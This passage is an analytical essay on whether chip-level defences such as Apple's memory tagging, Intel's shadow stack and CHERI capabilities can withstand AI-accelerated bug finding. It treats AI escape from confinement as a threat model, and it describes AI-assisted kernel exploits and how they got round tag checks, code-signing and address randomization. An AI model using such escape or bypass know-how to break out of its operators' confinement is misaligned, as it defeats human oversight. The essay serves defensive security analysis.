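# Whether hardware security can keep pace with software as AI grows more capable

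## The claim and what it rests on

Computer security depends partly on software, which a maker can change after selling it, and partly on hardware, the chips and circuits that run the software, which a maker mostly cannot change. A common claim in 2026 is that hardware has fallen behind and must improve. Part of the claim concerns malware, which is software written to do harm. Proponents say AI systems now find and exploit programming errors faster than people can repair them, so the chip has to stop attacks that arrive before the repair. The rest concerns AI escapes, in which an AI system acts outside the computing environment its operators meant to confine it to. They argue that software barriers contain errors like any other software, and the confined system may be good at finding them, so the barriers should be built into hardware too.

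The claim has no single author. In 2026 Eftimakis made the case about malware in *AI has compressed the attack timeline*, written for the CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the CHERI processor design. He argues that defenders have long relied on finding a bug, disclosing it, writing a patch and having users install it. This approach depends on attackers needing time, skill and scale, and he says AI removes all three needs. He concludes that patching cannot remain the main defence and that the machine must limit what an attacker gains from an unpatched bug. The Finnish electronics outlet ETN went further in February 2026, before the events that prompted Eftimakis. Its article *CHERI voi olla tärkein tietoturvahanke vuosikymmeniin* says that protection in the processor makes attacks technically impossible, whereas Eftimakis promises only fewer kinds of bug and less damage from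 the rest.

Eftimakis writes about criminals and spies who use AI, not about AI systems that escape confinement. An escaping AI is a different adversary because it starts inside the machine, often with permission to run code there. Evidence that a chip stops malware may therefore not show that it would stop an escaping AI.

### The layers of a computer

A computer is a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the chip, meaning the processor, which carries out instructions, and the memory beside it. The next layer is firmware, which is software stored on the device that starts the machine and runs before or beneath the operating system. On the shared machines of cloud companies, the next layer is a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. The operating system (Windows, Linux, macOS) hands out memory, files and devices to programs, and its core, the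 kernel, has power over all of them. Applications run on top, such as a browser, a web server, or the program through which an AI system does its work.

Each layer has to trust the one below it because it has no independent way to check it. A browser that asks the operating system for a file gets whatever the operating system returns, genuine or not. The operating system depends on the hypervisor in the same way, and every layer depends on the chip. Whoever controls a lower layer controls what the layers above it receive, and a defence in an upper layer cannot undo that. Engineers call a component the root of trust if every later security check assumes it is correct, and they try to place it as low in the stack as they can.

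Hardware can enforce some rules that software cannot. A security check in software is a set of instructions, which an attacker who controls the program, or a layer beneath it, can skip or overwrite. A processor can make the check part of every memory access, so programs cannot read memory without it. Hardware checks can also be faster, because circuits can run them alongside the access, while software has to run extra instructions each time. Eftimakis rests much of his case on this difference, writing that software versions of strong isolation slow programs too much and protect too weakly.

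But a processor works with addresses, sizes and permissions, and has no information about what a program is for. If a programmer's logic error lets someone log in without a password, every memory access involved is still valid, so the processor does not block any of them.

The argument for hardware depends on one kind of programming error, the memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to avoid such errors. Memory-safety bugs are common among serious bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them*, an opinion piece, cites a review by Google's Chromium browser team of 912 high- and critical-severity bugs since 2015. About 70% were memory-safety bugs. Microsoft reported a similar proportion in 2019.

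### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it judged too capable at hacking to release to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find zero-days (previously unknown bugs) in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, which are working methods of using a bug to gain unauthorized access or control. Writing an exploit used to take an expert weeks, but Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for one in the evening and had it by morning.

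The clearest measure of the jump is a repeated experiment on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of bugs into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old bug that could crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic had not trained the model for these tasks and says the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

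Mythos Preview found a memory-safety bug in a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language. Such languages normally prevent these bugs, but they let programmers suspend the safety rules because code that deals with hardware must at some point handle raw memory addresses. The bug was in code where the programmers had suspended the rules, and it let a virtual machine write into its host's memory. The model did not manage to build a working exploit from it, but the finding supports a central point of the hardware camp, that a safe language cannot guarantee memory safety where software meets the chip.

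In the report, the model could not exploit the Linux kernel from across a network, even after several thousand scans, because the kernel's layered defences held. It succeeded when it already had an ordinary user account, by chaining two, three or four bugs together. From this, Carlini and colleagues distinguished two kinds of mitigations, which are measures that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Some work by making an attack tedious, and a model can get past these because it can keep working through the tedious steps. Others are hard barriers, which keep their value. The distinction is not entirely clear, because they count the random placement of the kernel's code in memory as a hard barrier, yet in some of the attacks they describe, the model used a second bug to learn the placement. Much of the case for hardware depends on whether a given chip feature is a hard barrier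 or only makes attacks more tedious.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, since fewer than 1% of the bugs had patches and Anthropic withheld details of the rest. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that outsiders didn't know how often the model raised false alarms. They added that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models, so the problem isn't limited to Mythos Preview. They expected such models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, unless an attacker supplied the missing expertise.

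By autumn it mattered less whether one company had exaggerated. In October the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, announced two critical flaws that could let a remote attacker take control of a server. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that two groups found them, one with OpenAI's models and the other with Google's, and that people had suspected such an attack since 2004 but couldn't make it work. Some of the largest vendors and open-source projects now report about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago, according to a chart by the research group Epoch AI described in Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026).

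Repairs are harder to count. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to the model to fix their own software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity in the first weeks, and that checking, reporting and patching bugs, rather than finding them, became the limit on progress. Anthropic also scans open-source software, freely published code that much commercial software depends on, and keeps a public dashboard of the results. Coopersmith (2026) sent the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

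| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate bugs | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported bugs doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reports without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Not all of those need a patch, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check. "Patched" means only that the maintainers released a fix, which users may not have installed.

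Even the dashboard's count of 629 is in dispute. The detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard marks only 217 bugs as fixed, 15 more than in September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity. The dashboard's count rose by 208 in roughly the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it seems unlikely that repairs stalled. But the two public counts differ by a factor of three, which makes them a poor basis for precise claims. Schneier had complained in June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that something in the data looked wrong and that Anthropic would not release the details.

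Similarly, a bug can be real without mattering much. Security firms working for Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will not fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that, among bugs rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

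All of these counts leave out the partners' own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard, accepted part of the criticism, and pointed out that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, so a well-staffed company can evidently fix its own code much faster than volunteers can. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* puts the project's total at more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, far above any figure on the public dashboard.

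Attackers use few of the bugs that people find. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Bloomberg Opinion cites a Google count that puts the exploited share of all vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of the year at about 0.2%. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the news agency AFP that the historical rate was five or six percent and that he saw no sign of a rise (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). But he said that flaws now reach the tools criminals use within hours or days, when it used to take months. The time it takes to fix a bug is therefore more useful to track than the number of bugs.

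### Four views of what follows

Eftimakis and the CHERI Alliance argue that hardware must contain the damage from bugs. They reason that people will always find bugs faster than they can fix them, and that only hardware can contain the damage without slowing everything down.

Others think software can be repaired. Google cut memory-safety bugs from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 by writing new code in safer languages. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems produced patches in 45 minutes on average. Anthropic has begun using formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a program meets its specification, on more than 100 open-source libraries. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition.

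Chip specialists have their own reasons for doubt. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, which sells tools for checking chip designs, says a software fix can go out within days, while many silicon flaws can be fixed only with a new chip. It counts one hardware entry in the US vulnerability database for 2010 and 566 for 2025. On this view, hardware is too slow to fix and too flawed to be relied on for security.

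The last view is that most breaches come from the way people set up and run their systems, so neither chips nor code decides the matter. Most attacks do not involve previously unknown flaws, as Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* noted in April. Even Anthropic advises safer default settings and multi-factor login, which help whether or not a patch arrives in time. The figures support a weaker version of this view. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 survey, cited by Infosecurity Magazine. More than two-thirds therefore began some other way, and misconfiguration accounts for only part of those. Software flaws were still the most common single way in, ahead of stolen passwords.

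### Three tests of keeping pace

These views differ partly because "keeping pace" can mean several things. Three tests define the term precisely enough to apply it to each case.

The share of attacks stopped is the proportion of real attacks that a hardware feature blocks. It depends on the threat model, which states the attackers and attacks the designers set out to withstand. Attacks outside the threat model still count against the claim that hardware will stop malware. Anthropic's dashboard suggests a rough upper limit on the share, since about two-thirds of the roughly 95 public CVE records it lists carry a memory-safety label. The rest include forged certificates, login bypasses and injected database commands, which a memory check in a processor would not stop. The two-thirds figure may overstate what hardware could block, because Carlini and colleagues chose to concentrate on memory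 bugs. It also counts bugs rather than attacks, and one of the two Anthropic-found bugs that attackers have used was a database injection in the publishing program Ghost.

Soundness means that the hardware does what its maker promises. A chip feature can have a design flaw, leak secrets through a side channel (an effect of a computation other than its output, such as timing or power use), or leave open a path that its designers overlooked. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* reported that researchers used Mythos Preview in May to get past the memory protection in Apple's M5 chip. The attack alone did not show whether the protection had broken or the attackers had gone around it, which makes a big difference to what the maker has to repair.

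The claim also depends on how long it takes to go from discovering a flaw to having a fix running on the machines people use. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious software bug at two weeks. Installation takes longer. According to Bloomberg Opinion, many organizations still normally take 30 to 60 days for critical flaws, and one study found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. In the PHP case, details leaked before the patch came out, and the patch didn't cover older versions.

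Hardware can do very well or very badly on this last test. A working check already in the processor protects against a software bug on the day someone discovers it, without a patch. If the flaw is in the chip itself, its maker may be able to fix it by updating the firmware or the microcode, which is the processor's low-level instructions. Otherwise the flaw stays until the owner replaces the chip.

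## Memory tagging: Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Memory tagging is a hardware check designed to catch memory-safety bugs. The processor labels blocks of memory and the pointers to them, and stops an access when the labels differ. Apple put a strengthened version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, into its phones in September 2025 and later into its laptops. In May 2026 a small security company took over one of those laptops with the protection switched on, with help from Mythos Preview.

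### Two kinds of bug and one check

A running program requests memory in blocks from software called the allocator. The allocator sets aside a block of the right size and returns a pointer, which is a number giving the block's address. Two mistakes with pointers are especially common in C and C++.

The first is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block. Suppose it reserves 64 bytes for a name and then copies in 80. The extra 16 bytes land in the next block. If that block holds the user's access rights, the person who supplied the long name has changed those rights.

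The other is use-after-free, in which the program returns a block of memory to the allocator but keeps the old pointer. The allocator then gives the same memory to another part of the program, and any code that uses the old pointer reads or alters that part's data. Attackers try to arrange for that data to be something valuable.

An ordinary processor carries out both accesses, because the addresses are real and the program may use them. Arm, whose processor designs run most phones, published a scheme in 2019 that lets the processor notice the mistake:

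1. The hardware divides memory into slices of 16 bytes and stores a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each slice.
2. When the allocator hands out a block, it picks a tag, sets it on every slice of the block, and writes the same tag into spare bits of the pointer.
3. On every read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the tag of the memory it is about to touch.
4. If they match, the access goes ahead. If they differ, the processor raises an error and the operating system can end the program.
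5. When the allocator reuses a block, it gives the memory a new tag, so old pointers stop matching.

Storing four tag bits for every 128 bits of memory adds an overhead of 1/32, or about 3%, which matches the figure Tom's Hardware gives for Apple's version.

With only 16 tags, some wrong accesses will match by chance. If the allocator chose every tag at random, a single stray access would pass with probability 1/16, or about 6%. An attack that needed three independent stray accesses would succeed with probability (1/16)³, or 1/4096. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. For an attack that needs only one stray access, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which exceeds one half at the eleventh try. But each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record, and a failure in the kernel crashes the whole machine.

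This arithmetic covers only accesses to the wrong block. An attack that never makes one always passes the tag check. For example, if the name and the access rights sit side by side in the same block, they share a tag, so the processor does not stop a write that overflows from one into the other.

### What Apple added to Arm's scheme

Arm offered tagging mainly to help programmers find bugs. Apple's security engineers studied the scheme as a defence against live attacks and found weaknesses they could not accept, according to *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the post that introduced Apple's system. They worked with Arm on a revised specification, released in 2022, and then built chips and operating-system software around it.

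One weakness of Arm's scheme was that it could report a mismatch after a delay instead of immediately. The delayed mode runs faster, but it gives an attacker a short period in which the program keeps running after the bad access. Apple uses only the immediate, or synchronous, mode.

Another weakness was untagged memory, such as the global variables in which a program keeps its settings. The original hardware did not check accesses to it, so an attacker could overflow out of tagged memory and alter the settings. The revised specification requires an access that starts from a tagged region to have that region's tag, even when it lands in untagged memory.

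Apple also relies heavily on software. Its allocators sort blocks by type, or the purpose of the data in them, and keep different types in different areas of memory. A leftover pointer to one type of data then has little chance of reaching another type, and most exploits depend on that kind of overlap. The separation works only on whole 16-kilobyte pages, so Apple uses tags to protect small blocks of the same type from each other. Combining the two methods also saves money and time because the processor has fewer tags to check, and older iPhones without tagging hardware still have the typed allocators.

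Tags protect memory only while attackers don't know them. An attacker who learns a tag can forge a pointer that is certain to match, instead of guessing with a 1/16 chance of success. Tags can leak through speculative execution, in which a processor predicts the next instructions and runs them early, leaving traces in its timing even when the prediction was wrong. Apple reports that it designed its chips so that tag values cannot affect speculative execution, that it often reseeds the random generator that picks the tags, and that it limited what attackers can learn from Spectre variant 1, a well-known speculative attack. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more usable pieces of kernel code to make that attack 95% reliable.

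Apple says Memory Integrity Enforcement uses an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory for the tags, but gives no figures. The company describes the effect on performance only as minimal. At launch the system covered the kernel and more than 70 of the operating system's own processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Developers of other apps have to turn it on themselves.

1/16 is therefore the wrong figure for Apple's devices. The allocator always gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails every time, whereas random tags would let one in sixteen through. Reused memory also gets a new tag. At best, the 1/16 estimate applies to a stray pointer that lands on a distant block, and the typed allocators restrict which blocks those can be. Nobody outside Apple has published a single probability that covers all these cases, and it is doubtful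 that one exists, because the chance of catching an error depends so much on the bug.

Apple's own evidence comes from its in-house team of attackers, who worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. They took real exploit chains (several bugs used in sequence) that spyware companies had used against iPhones and tried to make them work on the new system. Apple shows six chains, each blocked at one or more steps. According to Apple, the team could not restore any of the chains by substituting newer bugs. Because Apple chose the attacks and judged the results, an outside test would be stronger evidence than another internal one.

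### The Calif exploit

That test came from Calif, the security company that attacked the M5 laptop. Its researcher Bruce Dang found two bugs in macOS on 25 April 2026. Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit. The exploit started from an ordinary user account, used only normal requests to the operating system, and gained root access (full control of the machine). The laptop ran macOS 26.4.1 with the kernel's tagging protection enabled. As far as Calif knows, it was the first public exploit of kernel memory on a Mac with this hardware.

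Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the work on the exploit. Calif writes that the model found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar kinds. Apple's protection was new, so bypassing it was harder for the model to do alone, and Calif credits its human experts for that step. Calif describes the project as a test of what the best models can do when paired with specialists, so the result should not count as the work of an AI alone.

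The exploit was "data-only", meaning that it changed data the kernel relies on without diverting the kernel into running different instructions. Since 2018, Apple has had a separate defence against such diversions called pointer authentication, which cryptographically signs important pointers and checks the signatures before the pointers are used. This defence is much less likely to catch an attack that doesn't change the flow of instructions.

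Calif withheld the details until Apple had released fixes, then described the two bugs on 27 July in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. Both were in code that connects a Mac to a file server, and exploiting either one required a hostile server.

The more serious bug was a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. The kernel sent the server a request and kept a small record of it. When the reply came, the kernel used a label in the reply to determine what kind of record it had kept, when it could have checked its own request. If the label was wrong, the kernel read an ordinary number as an address. The other bug leaked information. The kernel set aside memory for a download without clearing it, then passed the whole block to the user's program even if the server had sent nothing. The program therefore received whatever the kernel had left there.

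Memory tagging catches neither bug when it occurs, because neither is an overflow or a use-after-free. In the leak, the kernel reads its own block through a correct pointer, so the tags match. The kernel also reaches the misread record through a correct pointer, and a tag identifies only the block that a pointer belongs to, not the kind of data inside. A check could still apply later, when the kernel follows the false address, so the exploit also had to deal with that.

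Calif scheduled a talk on the complete exploit for 5 August at the Black Hat security conference and promised a full technical report afterwards. In mid-November, the July article was still the only one about this exploit on Calif's list of its Apple write-ups. The two bugs are public, but the steps that led from them to full control are not available in a form that other researchers can check.

Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6, twelve weeks after the exploit first worked. That is slower than the two-week average Anthropic gives for a serious software bug, though Apple's time should be counted from May, when Calif reported the exploit. *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* describes the type confusion as something that could crash the system and the leak as something that could disclose kernel memory. Each description is reasonable for a single bug, but a reader would not guess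 that the two together gave full control. Apple also credits researchers at Cisco Talos and three others with finding the type confusion, so a criminal could have found it too.

A software update fixed the problem, and no chips had to be replaced. The public evidence therefore suggests that the attackers bypassed the tag check using bugs it doesn't cover, although only the full report could rule out a weakness in the check itself.

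### An open-weight model tries the same bugs

Calif published the bugs as a challenge and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits from them. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes one attempt. The security researcher Matt Suiche gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The agent worked for about 43 hours over five days. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but told it when he thought it had reached a dead end. The agent wrote the account itself, so the results are self-reported. It also did most of the work on a virtual machine rather than directly on a Mac, which made the target easier than Calif's at some steps and harder at others.

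The agent never gained root access, but it reported that it could write a small value to a chosen location in kernel memory and read a few bytes at a time. It confirmed the write in several independent ways. Twice it switched off part of the system that checks whether code carries a valid signature, and the machine became unstable afterwards.

Two protections held. The kernel keeps the records of each user's rights in memory pages that even its own ordinary code cannot write to, so the agent could not promote its own account by editing them. Pointer authentication signed the pointers to those records and to other valuable objects, so a forged pointer caused an error on first use.

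A third obstacle was that the kernel's location in memory is randomized each time the machine starts. The agent spent two days on the problem and found the location on nine starts, but could not do so reliably. It attributes this to the quiet virtual machine, where the leak usually returned empty memory, and expects a busy laptop to reveal more. Carlini and colleagues counted random placement as a hard barrier, but in this attempt it stopped the agent on some starts and not others. The agent therefore planned to keep restarting the machine until it found the location.

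The tag check was not one of these obstacles. It is unclear from the account whether tag checks were active inside the virtual machine, so it is weak evidence about tagging and better evidence for the value of the layers around it, some of which are years older. Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but Suiche's blog did not list it in early September.

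### Whether the protection failed

If Apple's protection was meant to make memory bugs useless, it failed, because Calif found two new bugs and had a complete exploit chain within a week. Some people do describe the protection's purpose that way. The security blog ironPeak calls software defences a leaky bucket and writes that making bugs unexploitable is what works. Apple's report on its own tests can also suggest that new bugs would be useless, since its attackers could not restore any exploit chain by swapping them in. The comparison with Calif's result isn't exact, because Apple tested iPhone spyware that had to break in from outside, while Calif started with an account on a Mac.

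But Apple's stated goal was to make such attacks far more expensive, and it acknowledges in the same post that perfect security does not exist. Calif agrees that the system "was never meant to be hacker-proof". There are signs that attacks did become harder. Calif needed a pair of bugs of a particular kind, and it needed experts for the step that was difficult for the model. Mythos Preview had taken over the Linux kernel from an ordinary account without that help, according to Carlini and colleagues. Linux is a different target, so this comparison suggests that Apple's work had an effect but does not measure it.

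To properly measure how much the protection hinders attackers, someone would need to build the same exploit with it on and off and compare the effort. Nobody has published such a test. The popular comparison of five years at Apple with one week at Calif is a poor substitute, because Apple built a defence that applies to every covered process on every new device, including against bugs nobody has found yet, while Calif built one exploit that stopped working after a software update.

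On balance, the evidence suggests that Memory Integrity Enforcement still makes attacks more expensive, even though it can be bypassed. But most of that expense is expert time, which AI makes cheaper. Apple says the spyware chains it fears cost millions of dollars, while Calif names three people and one model behind its attack. If the next model can do the work that needed Calif's experts, attackers will pay less to get around the chip even though it blocks the same accesses as before. Calif makes a similar prediction. It notes that Apple built the system before Mythos Preview existed, and expects some of the many bugs AI finds to be powerful enough to exploit despite it.

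The result matters more for AI escapes than for ordinary malware because Calif's exploit started with roughly the same access as an AI agent that already has permission to run code.

### Android and x86 processors

Google's Pixel 8 became the first phone with memory tagging in October 2023, two years before Apple introduced its version. A talk proposal reprinted in Black Hat's *cfp sample submissions* describes ways to leak the tags that researchers had found by 2024. Apple's post cites similar work on Pixel phones, in which speculative execution revealed tags and let attackers bypass the protection in both Chrome and the Linux kernel. STAR Labs' *Cracking the Pixel 8* (2025) reports another bypass, through an undocumented signal processor in the phone. A tag check in the main processor doesn't necessarily cover other components that can access the same memory.

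Google has offered tagging to users in its programme for people at high risk of attack. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, had tagging before Apple did, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) points out. Apple argues that Android's tagging is less effective because it isn't integrated deeply enough into the operating system. The leaks give this claim some support, but it is a competitor's opinion.

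Most PCs and many servers use x86 processors from Intel and AMD, which don't have memory tagging yet. The two companies announced a shared design in October 2025, originally called ChkTag and now called Memory Tagging Technology. *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Mhassni, 2026), written for Intel in July, says that the full specification should appear later in 2026 and that Intel has already begun preparing the Linux kernel for it. Manufacturers must then make and sell chips that support it. Arm's scheme reached its first phone four years after it was published, and the iPhone after six. If x86 tagging takes the shorter of those times, it would arrive around 2030.

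Intel does have an older hardware defence, Control-Flow Enforcement Technology, on sale since 2020. One part of it, the shadow stack, keeps a protected copy of the addresses to which a program's functions should return, and the processor stops if the working copy has changed. Mhassni describes a test of the shadow stack using a bug that Mythos Preview found in the FreeBSD operating system. Calif had used Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the bug that gave an attacker full control of a machine from across a network. The exploit worked with the shadow stack off, but when it was on, the processor stopped the attack at the first altered return address.

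Intel had to write experimental patches for the FreeBSD kernel to run that test. The Linux kernel doesn't use the shadow stack for itself either, six years after the first chips with a shadow stack went on sale, although Linux applications can use it and Windows supports it for both the kernel and applications. The shadow stack also has a narrower purpose than tagging. It detects changed return addresses, and a data-only exploit like Calif's for the Mac doesn't change them.

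## Capability processors: CHERI

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes the pointer itself, whereas memory tagging leaves the pointer as an ordinary number and checks it against a label. Every CHERI pointer is a capability, meaning that it carries its own limits, which the processor enforces and software cannot forge. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project around 2010 with money from DARPA.

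### What a capability contains

An ordinary pointer on a modern processor is 64 bits long. A CHERI capability takes up 128 bits, plus one bit that the hardware stores separately. It has five parts:

- The address is the same 64-bit number that an ordinary pointer holds.
- The bounds are the lowest and highest addresses that the pointer may reach.
- The permissions state whether the program may read, write or run what is stored there, and whether it may load or store other capabilities.
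- The object type can lock, or "seal", the capability, so that nobody can change it or read memory through it without the right key.
- The validity tag is the separate bit. It marks the other 128 bits as a genuine capability.

Two full 64-bit bounds would not fit in this space, and early versions of CHERI used 256 bits. The current format stores the bounds roughly as scientific notation stores large numbers, with leading digits and an exponent (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reporting on a talk by Carl Shaw of the chip-design company Codasip). Bounds are exact for small blocks but rounded for very large ones. The allocator therefore has to leave padding around large blocks, or a pointer can stray slightly into a neighbouring block without causing an error (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in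 Production?*).

The hardware keeps one validity tag for every 16 bytes of memory, which increases memory use by less than 1%. If a program writes ordinary data over a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag. No instruction lets a program turn a number of its choice into a valid capability, so an attacker who knows where a secret is stored still can't make a pointer to it.

New capabilities can come only from existing ones. When the machine starts, it holds a single capability that covers all of memory. The operating system derives narrower capabilities from it for each program, and the program's allocator derives an even narrower one for each block it allocates. The instructions that do this can narrow bounds or remove permissions, but can't widen bounds or add permissions. Code can gain rights only by handing control to another part of the system that already has them, for example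 by calling the operating system through a fixed entry point.

### A write to byte 65

Suppose a program asks for 64 bytes and the allocator finds room at address 1000. It returns a capability with a lower bound of 1000, an upper bound of 1064 (the first address past the block), permission to read and write, and a valid tag. For an access of *n* bytes at address *a*, the processor requires

lower bound ≤ *a* and *a* + *n* ≤ upper bound.

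A one-byte write to the last byte of the block, at address 1063, passes because 1063 + 1 = 1064. A write to byte 65, at address 1064, fails because 1064 + 1 = 1065 is over the limit. The processor raises an error, or trap, before memory changes, and the operating system normally ends the program. The processor also checks the tag, the permissions and whether the capability is sealed. *PoisonCap* (2026), a paper on extending CHERI, explains that these checks are fast because everything they need is in the capability itself.

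Unlike memory tagging, this check doesn't depend on chance or on a secret, so an AI model that tries to write byte 65 a thousand times will fail every time. For this kind of bug, CHERI's bounds check is what Carlini and colleagues call a hard barrier.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compared memory tagging with CHERI by running small test programs 200 times each. They used a commercial server with Arm's ordinary memory tagging, which lacks Apple's additions, and Morello, Arm's research prototype of a CHERI processor.

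| Error | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a block from the allocator | 89% caught | Always caught |
| Overflow of a function's local variables or of global variables | Missed | Always caught |
| Use-after-free | 88% caught | Caught if the system cancels old pointers |
| Reading memory that still holds old data | Missed | Missed |

CHERI can also catch an overflow from one field to another inside the same block, such as from a user's name into that user's access rights. This requires the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) to give each field its own bounds. Compilers leave this option off by default because it breaks some existing programs. In small tests, the Munich researchers measured no slowdown from turning it on.

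They also found that neither method catches type confusion in general. The two bugs behind Calif's attack on the M5 laptop were a type confusion and a leak of old data, so both could exist on a CHERI machine. But the attack required the kernel to treat an ordinary number as an address, and on CHERI that number would have no valid tag. The processor should therefore stop the attack when the kernel follows the false address, though this prediction is based on the design rather than a test.

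### Memory that the program has given back

Bounds do not prevent use-after-free, because the old pointer is genuine and the address is still within its bounds. To prevent it, CHERI systems have to find and cancel old pointers, which is harder and adds more overhead than checking bounds.

CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, puts freed memory in quarantine. When enough has built up, the system sweeps through the program's memory and clears the tag of every capability that points into the quarantine. Only then can the allocator reuse the memory. An old pointer still works until the sweep, but it reaches only the abandoned block, not new data. This removes most of what an attacker gains from a use-after-free bug, but it leaves memory idle and requires the system to search for pointers.

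*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of sweeps. An earlier design, PICASSO, gives each capability an identification number, called a colour, and keeps a table of the colours that are still valid. Freeing a block changes one bit in the table, which immediately disables every pointer with that colour. There are about two million colours, compared with 16 labels in memory tagging, but they can run out. On one benchmark that allocates memory heavily, PICASSO increased running time by 38% and memory use by about 80%.

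FRESCO gives separate regions of memory their own sets of colours. It also cancels pointers to a function's local variables after the function finishes, which the earlier designs did not do. Gülmez and colleagues report a slowdown of about 4% on a standard set of benchmarks and roughly 10 to 14% on database software. They tested it in an emulator and on a reprogrammable chip, so these figures are estimates for a processor that nobody has manufactured yet.

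### Compartments

Capabilities can also divide a program into compartments, each with access to only the memory it needs. A browser could give its image decoder one capability to read a picture and another to write the decoded result. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious picture would have no capability to read the user's passwords.

Browsers already run risky code in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. But each process takes time and memory, and processes share data in whole pages of several thousand bytes. With CHERI, compartments can sit inside one process and share a few bytes by passing a capability. Shaw finds compartments more interesting than memory safety, because no mainstream programming language limits each part of a program to the rights it needs.

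A capability that leaks into the wrong compartment can undo this separation, since it may lead to memory that contains more capabilities. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026), Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues tested this risk by assuming that one of a program's libraries is malicious and already running in its own compartment. They found four ways for the library to escape its compartment on Morello Linux, two of which also worked on CheriBSD with its extra protections on. In a demonstration, the library read a private encryption key it was not allowed to access.

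These attacks worked because system software had granted capabilities that were too powerful or had left capabilities in memory that another compartment could read. The processor still enforced its rules. Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems and their tools, not the architecture, and note that compartments on both systems are still under development. The operating systems' developers can fix these faults with software updates.

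This is still an important result for confining AI systems, because the malicious library starts from the same position as an AI trying to escape. CHERI's bounds check holds even if the attacker's code doesn't cooperate, but a compartment's security also depends on the software that decides which capabilities go into it, and that software can have bugs.

### The FreeBSD test of April 2026

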